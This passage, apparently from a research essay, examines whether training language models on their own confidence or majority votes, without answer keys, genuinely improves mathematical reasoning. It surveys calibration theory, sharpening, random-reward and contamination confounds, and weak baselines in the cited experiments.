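If a developer sees the reward rise and infers that the model is getting better at mathematics, she is reasoning much as Roxanne does. The model is an external source, like Roxanne's gauge, so the developer needs a reason to trust its confidence before she relies on it. She could get one by checking the model's solutions to a few hundred similar problems against an answer key and finding that the confident solutions were right more often than the others. If she then rewarded confidence on the remaining problems, she would be generalising from a result she had checked. She could still be wrong if those problems differ in some important way, but any generalisation from a sample carries that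 risk.

A defender of label-free training might reply that all learning rests on assumptions nobody has proved. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, supports part of this reply. In the theory, a program learns to sort things into two classes, such as pictures with and without cats, by picking the rule from a limited set that makes the fewest errors on labelled examples. If the set is simple enough and there are enough examples, the chosen rule will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the set. This guarantee assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the examples, and it holds even if every rule in the set is bad. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory can justify a method only relative to the assumptions built into the choice of candidate rules.

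Labelled examples can still reveal when those assumptions are bad. If none of the candidate rules can tell cats from dogs, even the best one will make many errors on the examples, and the developer will see them. Majority-vote training instead measures error as the share of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each problem. Enough training can bring that share close to zero on almost any set of problems, including problems where the most common answer is always wrong, so this measure can't expose a bad assumption.

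Philosophers seem to have written little about this case. A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 on whether label-free training is a form of bootstrapping. The closest recent work is *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), which concerns AI agents, models that act by calling other programs, or tools. It points out that a tool may be another language model. If an agent calls such a tool to rate the risk of a task and the tool returns "high risk", the software stores this guess in the same way as a sensor reading or a database entry, and the agent then treats it as an observation.

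One proposal is to label tools by what they do. An observer, such as a sensor, reports on the world. A computation, such as sorting, transforms data the system already has. A generator, such as a language model, produces new claims, which the system should never store as observations. Under this scheme, counting votes is a computation, but the votes come from a generator. A pseudo-label is therefore still a generated claim, even though the training program puts it where a correct answer would normally go.

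This describes the problem well, but the proposed rule is too strict. Romanchuk and Bondar would treat a generator's output as weakly supported however good the generator is, and they argue that better models can't remove the circularity. But if a model has answered 95 out of 100 checked questions correctly, a developer has good reason to believe its next answer to a similar question. Agreement between its samples can also rule out guessing. Both are evidence about the answer, though the answer is still not an observation. The error is to give it more weight than the checks support.

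### What the experiments should show

If the parallel with Roxanne is right, label-free training should improve accuracy only where a model's confidence already tracks correctness. A researcher can test this by using an answer key to measure how often a model's high-confidence solutions are right before training, then comparing the later gains across models and kinds of problems. If a model improved a lot even though its confident solutions had been wrong more often than its hesitant ones, that would count against the parallel. A model might also improve by learning to answer in the expected form, but this would not count against the parallel if its well-formed solutions already had higher confidence scores and were right more often before training.

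Confidence should also rise whether or not accuracy improves. The reward curve of a run that damages a model should therefore look much like that of a run that helps, so someone would have to check the answers to tell them apart. If confidence regularly stopped rising or fell when a model began to concentrate on wrong answers, the training would provide its own warning signal, and the comparison with Roxanne's gauge would be too harsh.

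## How can a model improve without receiving new information?

Label-free training gives a model questions but no answers, so the trained model can't contain anything about the answers that wasn't already in the original one. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the correct answers to some known questions, $Y$ the original model and $Z$ the trained model. The training program computes $Z$ from $Y$, the questions and some random numbers, and never uses $X$. It follows that

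$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask why anyone should then expect a model to improve by training on its own outputs.

The inequality limits information, but accuracy can still rise within that limit. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and on every question 60% of its samples are right. A single sample then carries only about 0.03 bits of information about the right answer, out of a possible 1 bit. But the right answer is always the one the model gives the higher probability, so the model's probabilities carry the full bit. If training makes the model always give its more probable answer, each sample carries the full bit too. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, although the model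 contains no more information than before.

If the model's most common answer to each question had been wrong, the same training would have lowered accuracy from 40% to zero. So we still need to explain why a model's most common answers are often right, and why it doesn't already give them every time.

### Where the information came from

The link between confidence and correctness starts with the logarithmic penalty that pretraining uses. Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer a certain question give one answer and 30% give another. If the model assigns a probability of $p$ to the first answer, its average penalty is

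$$-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The average penalty is 0.69 at $p=0.5$, 0.61 at $p=0.7$ and 0.76 at $p=0.9$. It is lowest at exactly $p=0.7$, so the model does best by matching the frequencies in the text. A reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer creates no such incentive.

Learning to predict the next token doesn't guarantee calibrated answers, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how calibrated answers might emerge anyway. Suppose that on questions where a base model gives its most common answer in 70% of samples, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its pretraining loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely on those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's answers are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of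 this kind would lower the loss.

They then conjecture that pretraining makes such adjustments wherever they are easy to learn. To make them, a model needs a good estimate, before it writes the first word, of how its answers will be distributed. It could plausibly have one for a question about a capital city, but this is much less plausible for a long calculation whose result depends on steps the model hasn't written yet.

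Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, using questions from school mathematics, harder mathematics, trivia and difficult factual recall. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Models trained further to follow instructions were often over-confident. In one family, the version trained on example answers stayed better calibrated than the version that also had preference tuning. This fits the explanation, because training on examples uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, whereas preference tuning does not.

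Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were under-confident. On school word problems, their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it often won by only a weak plurality. This matters a great deal for training on confidence. Suppose that a model has two answers to every question and gives one in 60% of its samples and the other in 40%:

| | How often the favourite is right | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy if it always gives the favourite |
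|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Under-confident model | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The calibrated model's 52% comes from 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, assuming that the second answer is right whenever the first is wrong. Always giving its favourite answer raises its accuracy by only 8 points and makes it over-confident. The under-confident model gains 40 points, and its extra confidence is justified. This is probably part of why label-free training has done well in mathematics with written-out reasoning.

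Pretraining can also make a model confident in a common misconception. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their results not to hold on a well-known set of questions about such misconceptions.

The answer to one question can also be evidence about the answer to another. For example, a model that is unsure whether 91 is prime may work it out if its context contains its own answer to 7 × 13. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyse methods that use this kind of evidence. They measure the coherence of a set of answers by its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Their program repeatedly picks a question and samples a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. Over many rounds, it tends to settle on sets of answers to which the model assigns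 a high joint probability.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the missing supervision was already in the pretrained model. They prove that, among methods of a certain type, favouring coherent answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produced the true answers. But the guarantee requires the learner to have some correct answers too. Its error term has the number of those answers in the denominator, so it guarantees nothing when there are none, and the case without labels rests partly on a conjecture. Qiu and colleagues compare the result to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises principles and particular judgements until they fit together, although a good fit is little help if the starting point was bad.

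### Why a model doesn't already give its best answer

Anyone who knows the number 8,633 has, in the sense of information theory, all the information needed to know its prime factors. Learning that they are 89 and 97 still saves some work. This is true of all mathematical problems, because the question determines the answer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops this point into a theory: the standard measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, but computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power.

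Huang and colleagues apply this idea to language models. A model can easily compute the probability of a given solution, but finding its most probable solution can require an enormous search.

A model can miss the solution to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose that a solution has two steps, and the model begins with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, there are ten equally likely second steps. After B, one second step has probability 0.9 and another has probability 0.1. The most probable solution begins with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, while each solution that begins with A has probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, begins with A and so misses the most probable solution.

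Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because it makes the model begin with A even more often. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, study an alternative that raises the probability of each complete solution to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

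With $\alpha=2$, the model in the example begins with B 78% of the time. Tomihari and Sato prove that the difference between this method and lowering the temperature depends on how spread out the possible continuations are after each token. A program that uses only the next token's probabilities therefore can't reproduce the effect.

Training can build the result of this search into the model. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of a solution's probability under the original model, and a penalty with weight $\beta$ discourages drifting from that model. Tomihari and Sato show that the ideal outcome is then the distribution above, with $\alpha=1+1/\beta$. After training, the model can produce such solutions without a new search for each question.

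Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening. Under their strictest definition, a sharpened model assigns high probability to the original model's most probable solution on nearly every question. Greedy decoding will find that solution if its probability is above one half, because each of its tokens must then also have a probability above one half.

Sharpening takes little compute only if the original model produces its best solution reasonably often. If that solution has a probability of 0.36, a program needs about three samples on average to produce it once, but at 0.0001 it needs 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects every method that can only sample solutions and read their probabilities. An exact text of several hundred tokens is usually far less probable than that, so the researchers also give a looser definition of sharpening that accepts solutions nearly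 as probable as the best one.

Neither definition requires the most probable solution to be correct. Huang and colleagues tested whether it tends to be by sampling 50 solutions per question and keeping the most probable one. This was more accurate than taking one sample at random for every combination of model and task they tried, but more accurate than greedy decoding for only some. Taking more samples sometimes made the results worse, either because the model was poor at the task or because the most probable responses were too short to contain the necessary reasoning. They then trained models on their own most probable solutions for four combinations, chosen because the earlier results looked promising. Accuracy rose in all four, by 2% to 19% of its value under greedy decoding.

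Tomihari and Sato give a more exact condition for success. Let $r$ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. For a small increase in $\alpha$, accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\bigl(r,\ \log\pi(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

The covariance is positive if correct solutions have a higher log-probability on average than wrong ones. Squaring probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Accuracy on that question rises by about 16 percentage points if the first solution is correct, and falls if either of the others is.

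*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a model doesn't improve merely by matching its own output distribution, and that real self-improvement needs a further standard for judging changes. Sharpening goes beyond matching because it favors some outputs over others, but it still selects them by the model's own standard. If the model's scores stay fixed, the gains end once it always gives the highest-scoring solution.

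### What a majority vote does to the odds

He and colleagues work out the effect of an ideal update with the majority-vote reward. Suppose that the most frequent answer has a share $p$ of the model's samples, and the update changes this share to $q$. Solutions with that answer earn 1 and all others earn 0, so the average reward is $q$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, the ideal update maximises

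$$q-\beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

The bracket is the KL divergence between the new shares and the old ones. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each ideal update therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.72 if $\beta=1$. The other answers shrink in proportion:

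| Ideal updates | Odds of the favoured answer | Its share | Share of an answer that began at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.81 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 4.93 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 13.39 | 93% | 3% |

Accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 93% if the favoured answer is right, and falls from 30% to 3% if the runner-up is right.

The odds keep growing because the penalty at each update measures the distance from the model just before that update. If it always measured the distance from the original model, the odds would grow by one factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and stop, here at a share of 64%. Even then, a weak penalty would allow almost complete certainty, since $\beta = 0.005$ makes that factor $e^{200}$. The default training runs by He and colleagues use no such penalty, so $\beta$ is best read as part of an idealised model of training.

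### Does the share always reach 100%?

He and colleagues state a theorem about repeating these updates. They assume that the most frequent answer never changes and that its share rises at every update. They conclude that the share converges to 100%, with the remaining gap shrinking geometrically at the rate $e^{-1/\beta}$.

The assumptions in the main text guarantee only that a share keeps rising. It could go from 40% to 45%, then to 47.5% and 48.75%, with each rise half as large as the one before, and rise forever without passing 50%.

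The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal update. This is enough to prove convergence to 100%, but not at the stated rate. Even with ideal updates, successive updates multiply the gap in the table by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, and the factor only later approaches $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the factor approaches 0.94. The proof also wrongly applies the limiting rate in two inequalities before the share is close to 100%. The share still converges to 100% despite this error, because the gap shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every update.

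Experiments support the general prediction. He and colleagues trained a small model on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per update so that chance would hardly affect the vote. On each problem, the same answer won every vote, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 updates. With the eight samples per problem that He and colleagues normally use, the winner of a close vote can change between updates, so luck may decide which answer takes over.

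Their more general argument is only a sketch. It covers several other confidence rewards but not self-certainty, because it requires more probable solutions to earn higher rewards, which self-certainty doesn't guarantee. Intuitor may sharpen a model in much the same way, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

To see whether training corrects mistakes or strengthens existing preferences, He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from a standard mathematics test. The reward was the average log-probability of a solution's tokens, rather than a majority vote. They trained for 100 rounds on each problem, with eight samples per round, and recorded whether the model's greedy answer was correct.

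Training changed whether that answer was correct on only 3 of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that stayed right or stayed wrong.

The two corrections fit the idea that a model can fail to produce the solution it rates highest. On both problems, the greedy answer was wrong at first but the sample with the highest reward was usually right, as when greedy decoding began with A although the best solution began with B. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong. Three changes in one small model are too few to estimate how often training corrects a mistake. Training also makes a model whose greedy answer was already right give that answer more often when it samples, a benefit this test doesn't measure.

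Training on one problem can also change a model's answers to others, an effect the theorem doesn't describe. He and colleagues trained the same model separately on six problems for which its highest-reward samples were mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems still went from wrong to right. Training directly on those two problems had also corrected the answers, so the model's confidence already favoured the right answers there.

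Majority-vote training on 30 competition problems had a larger effect. Before training, a vote among 1,024 samples was right on 37.3% of the problems for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and on 50.8% for one with 7 billion. After training, the models' individual answers were right 48.9% and 68.1% of the time. If training had only strengthened the most common initial answer to each problem, accuracy should have ended near the voting figures. The differences amount to only about three and a half problems and five problems, but they suggest that the most common answer changed on some problems.

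One possible explanation is that the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Training on easier problems may strengthen habits that help on harder ones, such as writing out each step or giving the answer in the expected form. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, because the votes on one problem need not contain all the information in the model that could help solve it.

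### Averaging one person's guesses

People can also improve their answers without learning anything new. In an experiment Vul and Pashler published in 2008, participants guessed the answers to eight general knowledge questions and then, unexpectedly, had to make a second, different guess for each. As *Measuring the crowd within again* recounts, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was larger for another group, who made their second guesses three weeks later.

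A calculation with invented numbers shows why the delay might matter. Suppose that the true value is 100 and a person's guesses vary around 120 with a standard deviation of 30. The average squared error of one guess is the squared bias plus the variance, 20² + 30² = 1,300. Averaging reduces only the variance, and it does so less if the guesses tend to err in the same direction:

| Guesses averaged | Squared error if independent | Squared error if correlated at 0.8 |
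|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 850 | 1,210 |
| 5 | 580 | 1,156 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 1,120 |

Averaging even an unlimited number of independent guesses leaves the 400 that comes from the bias. If the guesses are closely correlated, the possible benefit is small and most of it comes from the first few guesses. *On an effective and efficient method* cites a study in which averaging five guesses by one person worked no better than averaging two. Researchers still disagree about how to measure the effect and how robust it is, according to *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*.

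A model's samples all come from the same parameters, so they resemble repeated guesses by one person more than guesses by a crowd. As with one person's guesses, a vote among them removes random errors but keeps systematic ones.

### Models that outperform the judge they copy

A closer parallel to training comes from psychology. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality test. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each psychologist's ratings, using a weighted sum of the test scores to predict them. The fitting never used the true diagnoses, but the models still tended to diagnose patients more accurately than the psychologists they copied, even on new cases.

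The advantage comes from consistency. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate two identical sets of scores differently, while the model always rates them the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a psychologist's underlying rule correlates 0.50 with the true diagnosis, and that the ratings correlate 0.80 with the rule because of random lapses. The ratings then correlate only 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 with the diagnosis. If a model recovers the rule exactly, its predictions correlate 0.50 with the diagnosis. It can't do better, because it also copies any mistake in the rule, such as giving one test score too much weight.

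Copying the rule can also discard some skill, because some of the psychologists' departures from a weighted sum reflected real patterns that the sum misses. The model outperforms the psychologists only if removing their noise improves accuracy more than losing that skill reduces it. Training on confidence involves a similar tradeoff, because it suppresses less frequent answers, some of which are right.

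In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes calls models of this kind "improper" because their weights are not the ones that best predict the outcome. A proper model takes its weights from cases with known outcomes, so it can correct a psychologist's mistaken view of a test score, but only if someone supplies the true diagnoses.

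## When does the training improve reasoning?

Consistency can help or hurt a language model overall, depending on the model and the problems, so researchers have to test the model on problems with known answers. Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train several models on 7,500 competition problems from a collection called MATH, and trained copies of the same models on those problems with the answer key. They then tested them all on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems of the same kind, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The table shows the percentage solved.

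| Model | MATH500 before | With Intuitor | With answer key | LiveCodeBench before | With Intuitor | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
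| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

On MATH500, training with Intuitor produced most or all of the gain that training with the answer key did. The small differences between the two methods mean little, because a score near 60% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two percentage points.

The programming result for Qwen2.5-3B is more surprising. After training only on mathematics, the Intuitor version solved 15.3% of the programming problems, while the version trained with the answer key did slightly worse than before training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Intuitor generalises better because it rewards the whole solution and not just the final answer. But the two larger Qwen2.5 models show no such advantage, and the 3B model's gain disappears if the penalty for drifting from the starting model is removed or made very weak. Training with Intuitor on 3,200 programming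 problems gave the same 15.3% as training on mathematics. The model may have learned more about how to write an answer than about programming.

### Voting on the test questions

Zuo and colleagues rewarded answers that matched the model's majority vote, and trained each model on the questions from the test it would then take, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500, and from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a much harder competition. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH500. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 500 questions with the correct answers, its accuracy followed nearly the same curve. The method occasionally failed. For example, a Mistral model solved 0.8% of the AIME problems before training and none afterwards.

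In October 2026, Lu and colleagues published a comparison in which they trained three models on MATH and averaged their accuracy over 12 tests of mathematics and science:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
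| Correct answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

Intuitor barely helped the Llama model. The model was able to improve, since training on correct answers added 2.9 points and training on majority votes added 2.4. Self-certainty may be a poorer guide to correctness in this model than in the Qwen models. The set-up also affects the result. Zhao and colleagues had found a gain of four points on MATH problems with the same model and method, while Lu and colleagues found a gain of 0.3.

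Lu and colleagues' method did better than training with correct answers on both Qwen models. That is odd, because a model's certainty can't add any information about which answers are correct to what the answer key already provides. Either the runs with correct answers could have been tuned better, or much of the gain on these tests comes from something other than learning which answers are right.

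### How often is the vote right?

With two possible answers, Wang and colleagues' condition for majority voting is that each sample is right more than half the time. If that probability is $p$, a vote of 15 is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}p^k(1-p)^{15-k}$$

If $p$ is the probability that a single answer is correct, the majority vote is correct 79% of the time when $p=0.6$ and 21% of the time when $p=0.4$, so training on the vote helps on questions where $p$ is above one half and hurts on questions where it is below.

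A developer can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether voting will help. Suppose one model is right 55% of the time on every question, and another is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 15% of the time on the rest, which also averages 55%. If training makes each model always give the more common of its two answers to each question, the first will reach 100% and the second will fall to 50%.

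When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes. On AIME 2024, the most frequent answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B made up only 16.6% of its samples before training, yet it was right on 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues add that even a wrong vote often produces a correct reward. If the vote picks 40 and the right answer is 36, a solution that ends in 12 still correctly gets a reward of zero. They call this a "lucky hit", and it made 92% of the rewards correct at the start of training.

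The figure of 92% is not much higher than the score of a program that gives every solution a zero. The model solved about 13% of these problems, so that program would have been right about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it. Lucky hits also don't help on the problem where they occur. If the vote is wrong, the reward goes only to a wrong answer, and any solution with the right answer gets a zero, just like solutions with other wrong answers.

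### Small training sets

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Each run had 600 updates, each on 32 problems, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer, but accuracy eventually collapsed with 512 or more. Repeating the runs with 32 and 512 problems using three random seeds gave the same results.

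They attribute this to how far training moves the model from its starting point. After 600 updates on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. They suggest that a model can memorise the answers it already favours on a few problems without changing much else.

Training on a test's own questions should be fairly safe because the set is usually small. He et al. tested this by training on the 40 problems of another competition, AMC 2023. Accuracy on those problems rose and then held steady. It also improved on AIME 2024, whose problems were not in the training set.

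### What if the votes are wrong?

He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of 64 samples. During training, each pseudo-label was the most common answer among only eight samples, so a few early steps had one or two correct pseudo-labels by chance. After 100 updates there were none. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

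This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reward works because it is usually correct. Lucky hits can't explain it, because more than 40% of the samples already had the favoured wrong answer, and that share grew until nearly every reward went to a wrong answer. A developer who had compared the pseudo-labels with an answer key would have expected the run to fail.

The training changed the model only slightly, which explains why it did little harm but not why it helped. The sharpening may have carried over, as in the single-problem runs, to problems where the model's favoured answers were right more often. Or the model may have picked up useful habits, which it can learn from wrong solutions as well as right ones. Training on the same 32 problems with random rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

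On either explanation, the pseudo-labels did not help by giving the model the right answers. The result undermines one defence of label-free training, that the model learns from its votes as a pupil learns from a generally reliable teacher. It doesn't refute the comparison with Roxanne, which predicts that accuracy will rise only where confidence already tracks correctness, because confidence could have tracked correctness on the test problems but not on the 32.

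### Learning the expected form

Automatic graders usually look for the final answer in a particular place, such as a box, and can mark a correct solution wrong if it isn't there. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues separated these two kinds of failure. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with a confidence reward and sorted its answers to MATH500:

| Updates | Right, in the expected form | Right, in another form | All right answers |
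|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |

A strict grader would count 28 more problems as solved, although the model found the right answer to two fewer. Zhao and colleagues reported a gain of 6.8 points, or 34 problems, with the same model and training set. Much of their gain may well have come from form too, especially since their model reached 61.8%, slightly above its final score, after only ten updates.

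The majority-vote results contain a similar clue. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of the middle level, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the program cut off any answer that reached 3,072. After training, these answers averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. On the hardest level, where mathematical ability presumably matters more, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

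If form explains the gains, models that have already learned it should gain less. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rewards did little to improve instruction-tuned models. They also blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model improved substantially, but one with 20% hardly improved. They attribute the difference to entropy, which was higher at the start in the blends that improved. But instruction tuning lowers entropy and teaches form at the same time, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them matters.

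Better form probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Zuo and colleagues also trained a Llama model that had already learned to write long solutions from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 51.7% to 69.2%, or about five more problems out of 30. And even if the reasoning is no better, an answer that is complete and in the right place is an improvement for someone using the model.

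### Do random rewards work too?

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend on its answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Since random rewards can raise accuracy this much, a gain from confidence training on the same model and test is weak evidence that confidence is a good reward.

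Random rewards raise each solution's probability as often as they lower it, so on average they shouldn't move the model in any direction. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping, the limit GRPO's formula places on each token's change, biases the model towards what it already tends to write. For this model, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it in mathematics. Other researchers have calculated that the bias is too small to matter, and *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

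Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that the gain from training depends heavily on the starting model. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from early in the next stage, which uses more carefully selected text. They trained each version 16 times, using the same stored solutions and the same random rewards for both, and tested them on computer-generated arithmetic problems. When the solutions came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%.

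In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one of 32 runs raised a model's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The training can therefore improve arithmetic without any real practice problems, provided that something in the prompt elicits the relevant behaviour.

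But runs this good are exceptions, and identifying them required marking the answers. A developer without an answer key could expect only the average gain.

Random rewards also can't explain all the gains from training on confidence. They had little effect on Llama models or made them worse, whereas rewarding agreement with the majority vote raised a Llama model's score on MATH500 by 15 points. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on random rewards in their set-up, its performance got much worse.

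### Memorised test problems

Some models may have seen the test problems in pretraining, which researchers call contamination. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model is likely to give a memorised answer confidently and often, so a confidence reward would favour it. Scores would then rise without any improvement on new problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that training with random and wrong rewards affects Qwen models by making them retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

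Generating new questions can avoid the problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) did this with calculation problems and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. Its accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly and erratically with random rewards, and collapsed with inverted ones. However, Mao and colleagues got gains from random rewards on generated problems, so memorisation can't be the only reason such rewards help. Both findings can be true if random rewards help only sometimes.

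Contamination is also unlikely to explain the 15-point gain from majority votes on MATH500, because the model trained was an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model that could complete so few of the problems. Zhao and colleagues' result with OLMo-2 is further evidence against contamination, since the model's training data is public and anyone can search it for the test problems. Intuitor raised OLMo-2's score by seven points, almost as much as training with correct answers did. However, the largest gains come from the Qwen mathematics models, for which contamination is the most serious concern.

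### Weak baselines and labelled checkpoints

A gain can also look large because the score before training was too low. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, Zuo and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 32.7%, while Lu and colleagues report 50.0%. Zuo and colleagues' trained model reached 73.0%, which is a gain of 40 points from the first figure and 23 from the second. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, which can shift their starting scores substantially.

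The same weakness affects research on training with answer keys. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reran comparisons using the same amount of computation, prompts and test versions, and several widely cited gains shrank considerably or vanished. In a fair test of label-free training, the original model would first get a good prompt and enough tokens to finish its answers.

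Researchers can also use correct answers to choose which version of a model to report. Training programs save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. For Intuitor and the other methods they compared with their own, Lu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on validation problems, which they could identify only with an answer key. The choice of model then depends on correct answers even if the reward doesn't. This matters because accuracy often declines later in a run, and someone without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop.

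Lu and colleagues reported results for both the best and the final checkpoint of their own method. Compared with the final checkpoint, the best one scored 1.3 points higher on Qwen3-1.7B, 0.7 higher on the Llama model and 0.1 lower on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so using labels to choose the checkpoint added little. It probably adds more for methods whose accuracy falls further. In a separate experiment, they trained two models on test questions for 80 updates, a number fixed beforehand, and accuracy ended above its starting point on all seven tests. This is better evidence that training can work where nobody has the answers, though only for their method.

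### Larger models and other subjects

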